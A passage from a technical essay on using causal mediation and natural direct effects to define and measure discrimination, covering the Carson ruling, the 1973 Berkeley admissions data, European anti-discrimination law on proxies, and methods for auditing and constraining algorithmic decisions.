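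Selection is less of a problem when a different person makes the later decision. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider prosecutors who decide from a written file whether to charge someone the police have arrested. The arrest may reflect the officer's perception of race, but it happens before the prosecutor perceives anything. X, race as the prosecutor perceives it, therefore does not affect the arrest or the file, and both can be treated as covariates. Comparing arrested people with equivalent files can reveal discrimination by the prosecutor if the researcher has everything in the file that influences the decision, a condition Gaebler and colleagues call "subset ignorability". This comparison does not measure discrimination in the arrest or in the officer's report. A researcher could likewise study a hiring manager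 who receives a shortlist from an agency separately from the agency.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that police force is harder to study, because the same officer usually makes both decisions and it is difficult to imagine changing the civilian's race between them. An early draft had concluded that concerns about this kind of bias "may be misplaced". Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) disputed that conclusion in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. According to *bias both ways*, a note on the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's website, they dismissed subset ignorability as a "knife edge" condition. The note instead describes it as a border between biases in opposite directions. In the table, stopped white civilians are more dangerous than stopped minority civilians, which hides discrimination against minorities. If stopped minority civilians were more dangerous in ways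 the files did not record, the same comparison could exaggerate discrimination in the use of force. The direction of the error depends on assumptions about how officers choose whom to stop.

### Path-specific effects

The NDE divides the paths from X to Y into those that pass through M and those that do not. A path-specific effect allows any division. Pearl defined it in 2001 by modifying the structural equations:

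1. Choose the paths to study.
2. In each equation, let inputs that arrive along the chosen paths respond to the change from x0 to x1.
3. Keep every other input at the value it would have had under x0.
4. Calculate Y and subtract Y(x0).

In a causal graph of sex (X), degree, placement and decision (Y), where each variable affects all the later ones, four paths lead from X to Y. If there are no hidden common causes, the data identify the effects along some combinations of these paths but not others.

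| Chosen paths | Outcome to compare with Y(x0) | Identified? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Y(x1, L(x0), M(x0)) | Yes |
| X → M → Y | Y(x0, L(x0), M(x1, L(x0))) | Yes |
| X → L → Y and X → L → M → Y | Y(x0, L(x1), M(x0, L(x1))) | Yes |
| X → Y and X → L → Y | Y(x1, L(x1), M(x0)) | No |
| X → L → M → Y | Y(x0, L(x0), M(x0, L(x1))) | No |

Pearl gave the last row as an example of an effect that is not identified, and left open the question of which effects are. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl later answered it. Without hidden common causes, and with independent background factors, the data identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. That is, no variable that X directly affects may lie at the start of both a chosen path and an unchosen one. The two paths that begin X → L must therefore be chosen together or left out together. When the condition holds, each variable's distribution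 uses x1 or x0 according to the arrow it receives from X. For X → M → Y, the average outcome is

Σl Σm E[Y | x0, l, m] P(m | x1, l) P(l | x0)

Shpitser extended the condition to models with hidden common causes. Observed variables linked by these causes, directly or through a chain, form a "district". X may not act on one member of a district along a chosen path and on another along an unchosen path. As Steen and Vansteelandt explain, this test is complete when the data also identify the total effect. Unrecorded ambition and the choice of degree prevent identification of the NDE for the same reason. Ambition puts qualifications and the decision in one district, and the NDE sets X to x0 for the qualifications and to x1 for the decision.

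Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along unfair paths. In their example, a construction agency considers applicants' sex, number of children and results on a strength test. They regard the direct effect of sex and any effect through the number of children as unfair, but allow the effect through strength because the work requires it. The same test would be unfair for an accounting job, so the choice of paths depends on the job. In census data on income, they also count the paths from sex through marital status as unfair.

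### Altering the diagram

Researchers disagree about what to do when the data do not identify the effect along the unfair paths. According to Nabi and Shpitser, the computer scientists Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu proposed deleting some of the paths from the protected attribute to the outcome until the effect becomes identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". They argue that if the researcher believes the original diagram, a calculation from a different one provides no assurance about discrimination in the real world. They would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that leaves discrimination in place.

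They suggest three alternatives. Researchers can measure the hidden confounder or a good substitute for it. They can calculate bounds, although nobody has derived these for every path-specific effect. Or they can study a wider set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. For example, if a hidden cause influences both the number of children and the construction agency's decision, the effect of X → Y alone is not identifiable, because it requires x1 for the decision and x0 for the number of children. Adding the paths through the number of children resolves this conflict, because both variables then use x1.

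Limiting the wider effect limits the direct effect only if all the added paths work in the same direction as the direct effect. If the direct effect were −0.10 and the added paths contributed +0.10, the combined effect would be zero, but the direct discrimination would remain.

The example with degrees and placements tests all these proposals. Deleting the arrow from sex to the degree amounts to assuming that sex never changes anyone's field, so the estimated NDE is zero even if the true value is −0.60. Measuring the confounder does not help, because the investigator already has every applicant's degree. Widening the set to all paths gives the total effect, which is also zero, because if the direct effect is −0.60, the effect through placements is +0.60 and cancels it. Only the bounds, from −0.60 to zero, include the right answer in both cases.

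## From a court's test for discrimination to a formula

Pearl used a sentence from an American employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, as his guideline for defining a direct effect. According to the district judge, Moody (1995), the company dismissed Cathy Carson, a print shop clerk, before her probationary period ended. Carson, the supervisor who dismissed her and the employee who replaced her were all white, but she sued for race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

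Moody thought that she could not make even an initial case because another white employee had replaced her. In April 1996 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, rejected that reasoning but still ruled against her. Following a recent Supreme Court decision, the judges wrote that laws against discrimination "protect persons, not classes" (FindLaw, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*). They imagined an employer who keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses his job because of his race, and the employer cannot undo this by hiring another black worker in his place.

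The judges wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and nothing else had changed. Carson could not show that her race had made a difference. Bethlehem described her as a mediocre employee who did not get along with her co-workers. She replied that a black colleague was more to blame, but the judges answered that courts decide only whether race was the real reason for a dismissal, not whether the dismissal was a good business decision.

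### Translating the sentence

Let x0 be the employee's actual race and x1 another race. Each phrase in the court's question then corresponds to part of the structural model.

| Words of the ruling | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| "had the employee been of a different race" | X equals x1 in the equation for the decision, while UM and UY stay as they are |
| "everything else had remained the same" | The mediators stay at M(x0) |
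| "would have taken the same action" | Y(x1, M(x0)) equals Y(x0) |

If the last two quantities differ, X has a natural direct effect for that individual. Pearl calls this condition a "direct literal translation" of the court's criterion. He quoted the ruling from an article by the statistician Joseph Gastwirth, with "had been the same" in place of the judges' "had remained the same". The judges' wording fits his definition slightly better, because M(x0) is the value the mediators had before the change.

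The phrase "everything else" covers more than mediators, but traits that race does not affect stay the same without any special rule. Pearl lets M stand for all the applicant's other attributes in the translation, but only for qualifications when he turns to the average. Any influence of sex through attributes that M then omits, such as an applicant's manner at interview, counts as part of the direct effect.

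Pearl's hiring example sets x0 to male and x1 to female, which suits the case of a man who asks whether he would have fared worse as a woman. When a woman sues, the court starts from her own sex and qualifications. It compares Y(x1) with Y(x0, M(x1)), which can give a different result. In the earlier scoring model, the woman with seven years' experience scored 18 points. Suppose the employer hires anyone who scores at least 20. As a man with the same seven years, she would score 21 and get the job, so she would win under the Carson test. Starting from x0, she would be a man with nine years' experience and score 27. If the employer treated her as a woman with those nine years, she would score 26. She would get the job either way, so her natural direct effect on hiring is zero.

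The formula also takes an average over people, which the court did not do. Pearl interprets this average as the change in male hiring if employers treated men's applications as if they were women's. The judges' own example shows how it differs from a ruling about one person. If white workers are spread evenly over the rankings, judging them by the standard for black workers would cut the share who keep their jobs from 50% to 25%, an NDE of −0.25 with white as the reference value. The individual effect is −1 for white workers between the two cut-offs and zero for all other white workers, so no one's effect equals the average.

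### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

Researchers often illustrate the formula with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than if sex and admission had been unrelated. But when the researchers examined each department, they found a statistically significant bias against women in only four and against men in six. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

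In mediation terms, X is sex, M is the department an applicant chooses and Y is admission. If nothing confounds these variables, the counts for the six largest departments are enough to calculate the natural direct effect.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | +20.3 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | +5.0 |
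| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | −2.9 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | +1.8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | −3.8 |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | +1.1 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | −14.2 |

Some copies of these data contain an error. *Berkeley Admissions Data* lists 313 men admitted to department B instead of 353, which lowers the number of male applicants there from 560 to 520. The larger figures match the totals in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* and the table in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*. The smaller ones would raise the NDE below from 7.1 points to 7.7.

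The mediation formula weights each department's difference by the share of men who applied there:

NDE = (0.203 × 0.307) + (0.050 × 0.208) − (0.029 × 0.121) + (0.018 × 0.155) − (0.038 × 0.071) + (0.011 × 0.139) = 0.071

If the departments had treated the men as they treated women, they would have admitted 1,389 of them instead of 1,198. The direct effect is therefore 7 points in women's favour, even though the overall gap is 14 points against them. The indirect effect explains the reversal. If men had applied to the departments that women chose, and the departments had still treated them as men, their admission rate would have fallen from 44.5% to 30.2%, almost exactly the women's rate.

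### Men as women, or women as men

We can also reverse the question and treat the women as men, leaving them in the departments they chose. At each department's admission rate for men, 555 of the 1,835 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who did. Their overall admission rate would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points, which is practically no effect.

| Applicants whose choice of department supplies the weights | Average advantage of being a woman (points) |
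|---|---|
| Men | +7.1 |
| Women | +0.1 |
| Everyone | +4.3 |

Department A accounts for most of the difference between these results. Women had a 20-point advantage there, but only 6% of the women applied there, compared with 31% of the men. Of the 191 extra men in the first calculation, 168 are in department A. In the second calculation, the women's losses in A, B, D and F roughly cancel their gains in C and E. The University of Pennsylvania page uses the third set of weights and reports adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

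The choice of reference group depends on whose treatment is in dispute. In 1973 Berkeley was suspected of rejecting women because of their sex, so the appropriate average is over the departments the women applied to, and it is close to zero. Pearl also starts from the women when he discusses Berkeley in a later book. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, quote his imaginary experiment, in which female candidates keep their choice of department but write "male" on the form. His 2001 hiring example starts from the men, so applying it to Berkeley without changing the reference group would address a different complaint. The figure of 7.1 is also less certain than the other, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, because it applies the admission rates of 133 women to the 1,385 men who applied to departments A and B.

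Reversing the direction can even turn an advantage into a disadvantage. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", to show how biases can cancel. Machismatics admits 250 of 400 men and 50 of 200 women. Social warfare admits none of 150 men and 200 of 450 women. Their measure was the difference between the number of women admitted and the number expected if each department had admitted women at its overall rate. Here it is zero, because the shortfall of 50 women in machismatics offsets the surplus of 50 in social warfare. But the natural direct effects are not zero. Treating the men as women would lower their admission rate by 15 percentage points, and treating the women as men would lower theirs by 19, because each sex applies mostly to the department that favours it. The first figure alone would suggest discrimination against women, and the second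 alone would suggest discrimination against men.

By the same comparison, the real university's departments had admitted 60 more women than expected. Bickel and colleagues concluded that admissions committees seemed quite fair on the whole and that the gap arose from earlier schooling and socialisation, which steered women towards crowded fields. They had to assume that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified, and they acknowledged that this was not true everywhere.

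### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal objected that the comparison within departments fails if a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues describe his exchange with Bickel, which appeared in a 1977 book.

For example, suppose one department prefers applicants from within the state and another prefers applicants from outside it. Each admits 80% of the men it prefers and 60% of other men, but only 60% of the women it prefers and 40% of other women. Being a woman therefore lowers every applicant's chance of admission by 20 percentage points. If every woman applies to the department that prefers applicants like her, and every man applies to the one that does not prefer applicants like him, each department admits 60% of its men and 60% of its women. Pearl's formula then gives zero with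 either set of weights, but the true effect of treating the men as women is −20 percentage points.

Bhadane and colleagues found that most later authors who used the Berkeley example ignored this problem. They therefore allowed for an unrecorded cause linking department and admission, and asked whether the data could still have arisen without any direct influence of sex. Their test uses the fact that, without such an influence, a department that would admit someone as a man would also admit them as a woman. The share of all men who apply to a given department and are admitted, plus the share of all women who apply there and are rejected, therefore cannot exceed 100%. The same limit applies with the sexes exchanged, and to the larger admitted share plus the larger rejected share, whichever sex each comes from.

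The Berkeley data satisfy this condition, so Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these records. The test was unlikely to reveal a violation, since the sum is only 32% even for department C, which comes closest to the limit. Bounds on the controlled direct effect are also uninformative. If hidden confounding is possible, the effect of being a woman on admission to department A, had everyone applied there, could be anything from −0.84 to +0.80, because most applicants of both sexes applied elsewhere.

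### From illustration to definition

Pearl used the court's test to explain the natural direct effect. Computer scientists later used this quantity to define discrimination, often with Berkeley admissions as their example. They usually treated the arrow from sex to admission as unfair and the path through choice of department as fair. If women avoided a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly, the places they lost as a result would be an indirect effect and would not count as discrimination under this definition.

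In 2017 Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu defined direct discrimination as the path-specific effect along the arrow from the protected attribute X to the decision Y. They used a second measure for paths through attributes that can stand in for race, such as postcode. Nabi and Shpitser's definition is broader, and reduces to the natural direct effect when only the arrow X → Y is unfair.

Also in 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a definition that changes the proxy instead of the protected attribute. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), they counted a variable as a proxy if the protected attribute affects it and the investigator chooses to label it as one. Under their definition, an algorithm discriminates by proxy if intervening on the proxy changes the algorithm's prediction. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring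 model that relies on years of programming experience and almost ignores an applicant's degree subject. Studying computer science leads to more programming, so changing the subject would change the experience and hence the score, and the model could therefore discriminate through degree subject. This definition doesn't require imagining a person as another sex or race, which some critics consider incoherent.

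Other researchers rejected the restriction to certain paths. Matt Kusner and colleagues called a decision counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, and everything that follows from it, would leave the distribution of the decision for that person the same. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, in the Berkeley model, this criterion requires equal overall admission rates for men and women, so it would hold the university responsible for where people applied. Kusner's group included a path-dependent version in an appendix, motivated by the Berkeley case. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) still used the natural effects, building from them three measures that express direct, indirect and total discrimination as proportions.

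### Intent and the comparable person

Although the definition began with an American ruling, it fits European law better in one respect, because it does not depend on intent. The equation fY does not record why an employer treats women differently, so a deliberate policy and an unconscious habit can produce the same NDE. Weerts and colleagues explain that disparate treatment in US law requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Direct discrimination in EU law requires neither intent nor moral fault. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) makes the same point about UK law. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, adds that an employee in the UK has a claim for direct discrimination if a manager's implicit bias affected the outcome, though the EU's Court of Justice has been less explicit about this.

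EU law also provides for the counterfactual comparison. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a claimant to rely on a hypothetical comparator. For a rejected woman, the comparator is a man with her qualifications, and his outcome is Y(x0, M(x1)). *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of an algorithm that ranked food-delivery riders, notes that the judge in a lawsuit over the algorithm used a similar definition and cited a decree that expressly included hypothetical comparisons.

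On both sides of the Atlantic, though, the claimant is usually one person. If department E at Berkeley rejected a woman because of her sex, an average effect of zero would be no defence to her claim. Nor would a large average prove that any particular woman would otherwise have been admitted. Bickel and colleagues wrote that their conclusion did not rule out individual cases of prejudice. Measures for smaller groups come closer to answering the court's question, but the average is at best evidence about a pattern.

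A counterfactual test can also miss prejudice that did not change the outcome. For example, an employer might count a woman's sex against her but would have rejected her anyway because she had no licence. Under the Carson test, this is not discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose instead that direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards the protected attribute as a factor in favour of doing so. By this definition, the employer discriminated. European case law also tends towards this view. Weerts and colleagues find that the attribute need not be the only or main cause, as long as it had a significant influence. In the US, Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to cover cases in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

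### When a mediator counts as the attribute itself

The largest mismatch between the NDE and the law concerns proxies. In James v Eastleigh, a British council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man between those ages had to pay while a woman of the same age did not. If M is whether someone has reached pension age, the man's natural direct effect is zero, because a woman who had not reached it would also have had to pay. The courts nevertheless found direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues discuss this case and two others that help show where the NDE and the law differ.

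| Case | Mediator | Total effect of the claimant's sex | Effect with the mediator held fixed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James v Eastleigh: a man under 65 pays to swim | Reaching pension age | Yes | None | Direct discrimination |
| Dekker: an employer turns down a pregnant applicant | Pregnancy | Yes | No comparable man exists | Direct discrimination |
| B v A: a manager dismisses an employee after their relationship ends | The relationship and its breakdown | Yes, as she argued | None, if he would have dismissed a man after a similar breakdown | No direct discrimination |

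In B v A, the employee argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. The tribunal held that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down and that her sex was only part of the background. Only the natural direct effect gives the right answer in this case, while only the total effect does in James v Eastleigh. European judges often ask the "but for" question, but Weerts and colleagues stress that these judges have never made it the whole test.

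Dekker shows how the choice of reference group can completely hide discrimination. With men as the reference, pregnancy has a weight of zero in Pearl's formula, so the NDE would be zero even if an employer rejected every pregnant applicant. If women are the reference instead, the formula requires the employer's hiring rate for pregnant men, so positivity fails.

An investigator can make the NDE agree with these rulings by leaving pension age and pregnancy out of M, so that their influence counts as direct. However, if an omitted variable also affects a mediator that remains in M, it can become a recanting witness that prevents identification. Motherhood, for example, may reduce experience as well as provoke prejudice.

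Which variables to omit is an unsettled legal question. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, though not everyone with the attribute need be disadvantaged. The Court of Justice asks whether the criterion is "inextricably linked" to the attribute and applies this test more broadly. It held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion. A ban on large, conspicuous signs might be, because some religions require such signs, even though people may also wear them for political reasons. In another case, the court refused to treat country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin.

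Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, challenged the consensus that biased algorithms mainly fall under indirect discrimination law, arguing that some discriminate directly. With Weerts, they later split the question into two parts, first whether a variable, or several in combination, can stand in for the protected attribute, and then whether the algorithm uses it in a way that leads to worse treatment. They illustrate the first part with US census data that include a column for each person's relationship to the head of the household. In practically every case, those listed as husbands are male and those listed as wives are female. A lender could delete the column for sex and still penalise wives. An analyst who treated the relationship column as a mediator would report the penalty as an indirect effect, although Weerts and colleagues consider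 the category almost certainly inextricable from sex.

The classification matters because an employer in the EU can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination. The Court of Justice forbade insurers to set premiums by sex even though sex helps predict claims. In US law, most scholars have assumed that leaving the protected attribute out of an algorithm is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other variables to disadvantage a group. That leaves disparate impact as the usual ground for challenging a proxy.

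Federal support for such challenges has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the order did not change that law, so employees could still sue on that ground themselves. Two months later, in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services, the Supreme Court held that claimants from a majority group need not meet a higher standard of proof than other claimants. The Seventh Circuit had already judged Carson's claim without such a standard. The Ames ruling would not help a woman whom an algorithm penalised for being listed as a wife. Without evidence of intent, she would probably have to bring a disparate-impact claim at her own expense.

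## Measuring and removing the direct effect in an algorithm's decisions

An investigator who suspects an algorithm of direct discrimination must first decide which outcome Y stands for. When an employer trains a hiring model on its own files, Y could be any of three outcomes, each with its own natural direct effect.

| Outcome (Y) | Example | Meaning of a direct effect of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Past human decisions | Whether recruiters made an offer | Recruiters treated equally qualified men and women differently |
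| The real-world outcome that the model predicts | Whether a recruit stays for two years | Sex affects staying by some route outside M, with or without anyone's discrimination |
| The model's own output | A score or recommendation | The model treats otherwise identical records differently |

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) studies lenders' past decisions rather than those of a model that might be trained on them. In 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022, it finds a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in denial rates. It attributes about 77% of the gap to financial mediators and treats the other 23%, or 1.8 points, as a lower bound on direct discrimination. The 23% would also include the effect of anything about applicants' finances that lenders saw but the records omit.

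A model can inherit a direct effect from its training data. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) prove that the most accurate score based on X, M and C has the same direct effect as the outcome it predicts, if there is no hidden confounding. Turning the score into a decision can change that effect. In their example, recruiters hired 51% of men and 49% of women, and the files record only each applicant's sex. The most accurate score is therefore 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no woman, and the direct effect grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

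A cut-off can also remove a direct effect. Suppose the recruiters had hired 62% of men and 60% of women with degrees, and 12% of men and 10% of women without degrees. The same rule would select exactly the applicants with degrees, so sex would have no direct effect on the decision.

### Querying a model

If an auditor can run the model, she can measure its direct effect without estimating anything about how it works:

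1. Take the records of people with X = x0.
2. Run the model on each record.
3. Change X to x1, leave every other input alone, and run the model again.
4. Average the change in output.

Suppose a program scores applicants by the earlier equation with an interaction term, −10X + 3M + XM, where M is years of experience. A man's record contains M(x0), the qualifications he has as a man, so the second run produces Y(x1, M(x0)) for him.

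| Man's experience | Score as a man | Score with sex changed to female | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| 8 years | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| 12 years | 36 | 38 | +2 |
| Average | 24 | 22 | −2 |

The auditor needs no cross-world assumption because she observes both outputs for the same man. Hidden confounding of the mediators with the output is not a problem either, since the record is the model's only input. If the output is partly random, she can run the model on each record several times and average the results.

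The result is a counterfactual direct effect, because it covers only people who actually have x0. It equals the NDE for the whole population if the covariates have the same distribution in both groups and nothing else confounds X with M. If the distributions differ, the auditor can reweight the men's results to match the whole population's covariates.

This simplicity depends on treating every input other than X and C as a mediator. Suppose the model uses the number of children a person has, and the auditor wants to count any penalty for having children as part of the direct effect. She would then need to know how many children each man would have had as a woman. The men's records do not contain that number, so she would need further assumptions to estimate it.

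### When the model never receives the attribute

If X is not an input, changing it cannot alter the output, so the direct effect is by definition zero for everyone, even if the employer had chosen the other inputs in order to exclude women. The dispute is then about those inputs. For instance, the penalty on wives in the earlier lending example becomes a direct effect if the auditor treats "husband" and "wife" as values of X and changes one to the other.

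Leaving out X can also make a proxy more influential. In the earlier linear model, being a woman lowers experience by two years and the score by four points at any given experience, and each year adds three points. Suppose half the applicants are women and experience has a standard deviation of three years within each sex. A regression that omits sex gives each year 3.2 points instead of 3, because low experience partly indicates that an applicant is a woman. The new model still has no direct effect of sex, but it predicts a gap of 6.4 points between the average man and woman, although experience accounts for only 6 points of the real gap.

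It is therefore surprising that *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) reports direct effects for models that were not given the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to keep realistic relationships between sex, race, names, addresses, education and experience. Language models and vision models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. In 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state sex or race, the estimated NDE differed significantly from zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names and education and then used it directly.

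But names and education are mediators in their analysis, so any such inference should have an indirect effect. The result may come from how they estimated the effects. To make estimation more stable, they replaced each first name with broad categories, including whether it was typically male, typically female or neutral. Few men have names in the female category, and those who do probably have less distinctively female ones. Men and women within the category therefore still differ in their names, and the influence of that difference is counted in the direct effect.

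One set of results is consistent with this explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored accountants, men had a total advantage of 1.1 points. The analysis split this into a direct advantage of 5.3 points, a disadvantage of 6.2 through names and addresses, and an advantage of 2.0 through qualifications. The true direct effect would be zero with exact names among the mediators.

The study does not, however, count photographs as mediators. When the researchers attached generated portraits to the résumés, the direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons.

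### Estimating the effect from past records

Investigators who cannot query the decision-maker have to estimate Pearl's formula from records. Too few applicants share exactly the same qualifications and covariates to compare them directly, so investigators fit statistical models. Nabi and Shpitser compare three estimators, which use different combinations of a model for the outcome, E[Y | x, m, c], a model for the mediator, P(m | x, c), and a model for the attribute, P(x | c).

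The plug-in estimator puts the first two models into the formula and averages over everyone's covariates. If the outcome model is wrong, the estimate will usually be wrong too, however large the sample.

The weighting estimator uses recorded outcomes instead of an outcome model. It gives each person i with x1 the weight

P(mi | x0, ci) / {P(x1 | ci) P(mi | x1, ci)}

so that their mediators match the distribution under x0. In Pearl's homework example, 75% of pupils in the programme do a lot of homework, compared with 40% outside it. Of 100 pupils in the programme, 60 pass after a lot of homework and 10 pass after little. Leaving aside P(x1), which is the same for everyone here, the first group has a weight of 0.40/0.75 and the second a weight of 0.60/0.25. The weighted number of passes is 32 + 24 = 56, which gives a pass rate of 0.56. Subtracting the rate of 0.24 outside the programme gives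 the same NDE as before, 0.32. The method becomes unstable when a mediator value is common under x0 but rare under x1, because a few people then receive enormous weights.

The triply robust estimator combines all three models. Let η(c) be the plug-in prediction of Y(x1, M(x0)) for people with covariates c:

η(c) = Σm E[Y | x1, m, c] P(m | x0, c)

The estimator averages η(ci) over everyone and adds two corrections:

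- For each person with x1, it takes the difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome model's prediction, and multiplies it by the weight above.
- For each person with x0, it takes the outcome model's prediction under x1 with that person's actual mediator, subtracts η(ci), and divides by P(x0 | ci).

The estimator averages each correction over the whole sample. The first corrects for errors in the outcome model, and the second for errors in the mediator model. The estimate approaches the right answer in large samples if any two of the three models are correct. No estimator corrects for a hidden confounder or a failure of cross-world independence.

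Nabi and Shpitser tested the estimators on 4,000 simulated records. They randomised X and used correct models for the attribute and the mediator. The weighting and triply robust estimators both gave an NDE of 3.01, close to the 3.06 or so that the simulation's equations imply. The plug-in estimator with a wrong outcome model gave 2.7. The paper labels these figures ratios, but the equations show they are differences.

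### Training under a constraint

The error of 0.3 matters more when someone uses the estimate to remove discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser train a model by choosing the best-fitting parameters that keep the estimated unfair effect between two limits, which were −0.5 and 0.5 in the simulation. With the wrong outcome model, training kept the plug-in estimate within these limits but did not remove the effect, which was 3.07 when estimated on the same constrained model with the triply robust estimator.

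Nabi and Shpitser describe the result of successful training as a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one in which the unfair effect is within the limits. New applicants still come from the real world, so their records do not fit this distribution. The solution in the 2018 paper is to ignore whatever the constraint has altered and average over it. With the plug-in estimator, an applicant's prediction is

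Σm E*[Y | x, m, c] P*(m | x, c)

where the asterisks mark the constrained models. This prediction uses her sex and covariates but not her actual qualifications.

Such a model can fail the test of changing X in a record. In the linear example, the constraint removes sex from the equation for the score, which leaves 3.2 points for each year of experience. Averaging over experience then predicts a score 6.4 points lower for every woman than for every man, whatever their experience. The constraint has removed the direct effect from the model of the outcome, but the program that issues the predictions now has a large one. If the program used each applicant's actual experience instead, changing the recorded sex would not change the prediction.

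Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, acknowledge that the averaging is inefficient and that the constrained optimisation is hard to solve. They rewrite the outcome model so that the unfair effect becomes a single coefficient, which standard software can set to zero. This method works when the unfair paths include the direct one. They also add new applicants to the training data and treat their outcomes as missing, so the predictions can use those applicants' qualifications. If applicants arrive one at a time, the model has to be retrained for each one.

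### Reoffending and income

Nabi and Shpitser tried their 2018 method on two datasets, one of which contains scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained scores for more than 11,000 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In the analysis, x0 is white and x1 is Black, M is prior convictions, C is age and sex, and Y is whether the person reoffended within two years.

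The Adult dataset has 48,842 records, which list each person's sex, work, education, marital status and whether they earned more than $50,000. Here the unfair effect includes the direct path from sex to income and the paths through marital status.

Both analyses use odds ratios, for which 1 means no effect. Nabi and Shpitser constrained each ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, and trained another model without the protected attribute.

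| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio along the unfair paths | 1.3 | 3.16 |
| Accuracy without a constraint | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the constraint | 66.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy without race (COMPAS) or sex (Adult) | 64.0% | 42% |

On COMPAS, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while leaving out race lowered it by 3.8. The ratio of 1.3 means that the odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if white defendants were Black and had the same prior convictions. Poverty, policing and unemployment could all contribute to this difference, because none of them is in M. Preventing a model from using the difference may be good policy, but it is a difference in reoffending, not in decisions by a judge or by Northpointe, so it does not measure discrimination by any particular decision-maker.

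Nabi and Shpitser also tried to assess Northpointe's own score. They had neither its model nor all its inputs, so they fitted a substitute model that predicts a high or low score from prior convictions, age and sex. They left out race because Northpointe does not use it. They estimated a direct odds ratio of 2.1 and called their best guess at Northpointe's model "severely discriminatory".

Race cannot directly affect the stand-in's predictions, which are the same for x1 and x0 at every m and c, so Pearl's formula gives an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect. The 2.1 arises because the calculation required only that the scores match the stand-in on average among people with the same m and c, so Black and white defendants within those groups could still have different scores. The difference may come from inputs missing from the data, such as family history and social status, which COMPAS also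 considers. Those inputs could be proxies for race, but their influence would be indirect if M included them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also defines a direct effect of race on a recidivism score with prior records held fixed, but uses partial identification, which seeks a range of possible values.

Leaving out sex is not a credible explanation for the 42% accuracy on Adult. There are only two income classes, so reversing the model's answers would raise its accuracy to 58%, and always guessing the lower class would be right about three-quarters of the time. The model could also still use education, occupation, working hours and marital status. The figure more likely reflects a fault in the fitting or the evaluation. Even the constrained model's 72% is unimpressive next to always guessing the lower class. Its predictions averaged over each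 person's education, occupation and hours, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

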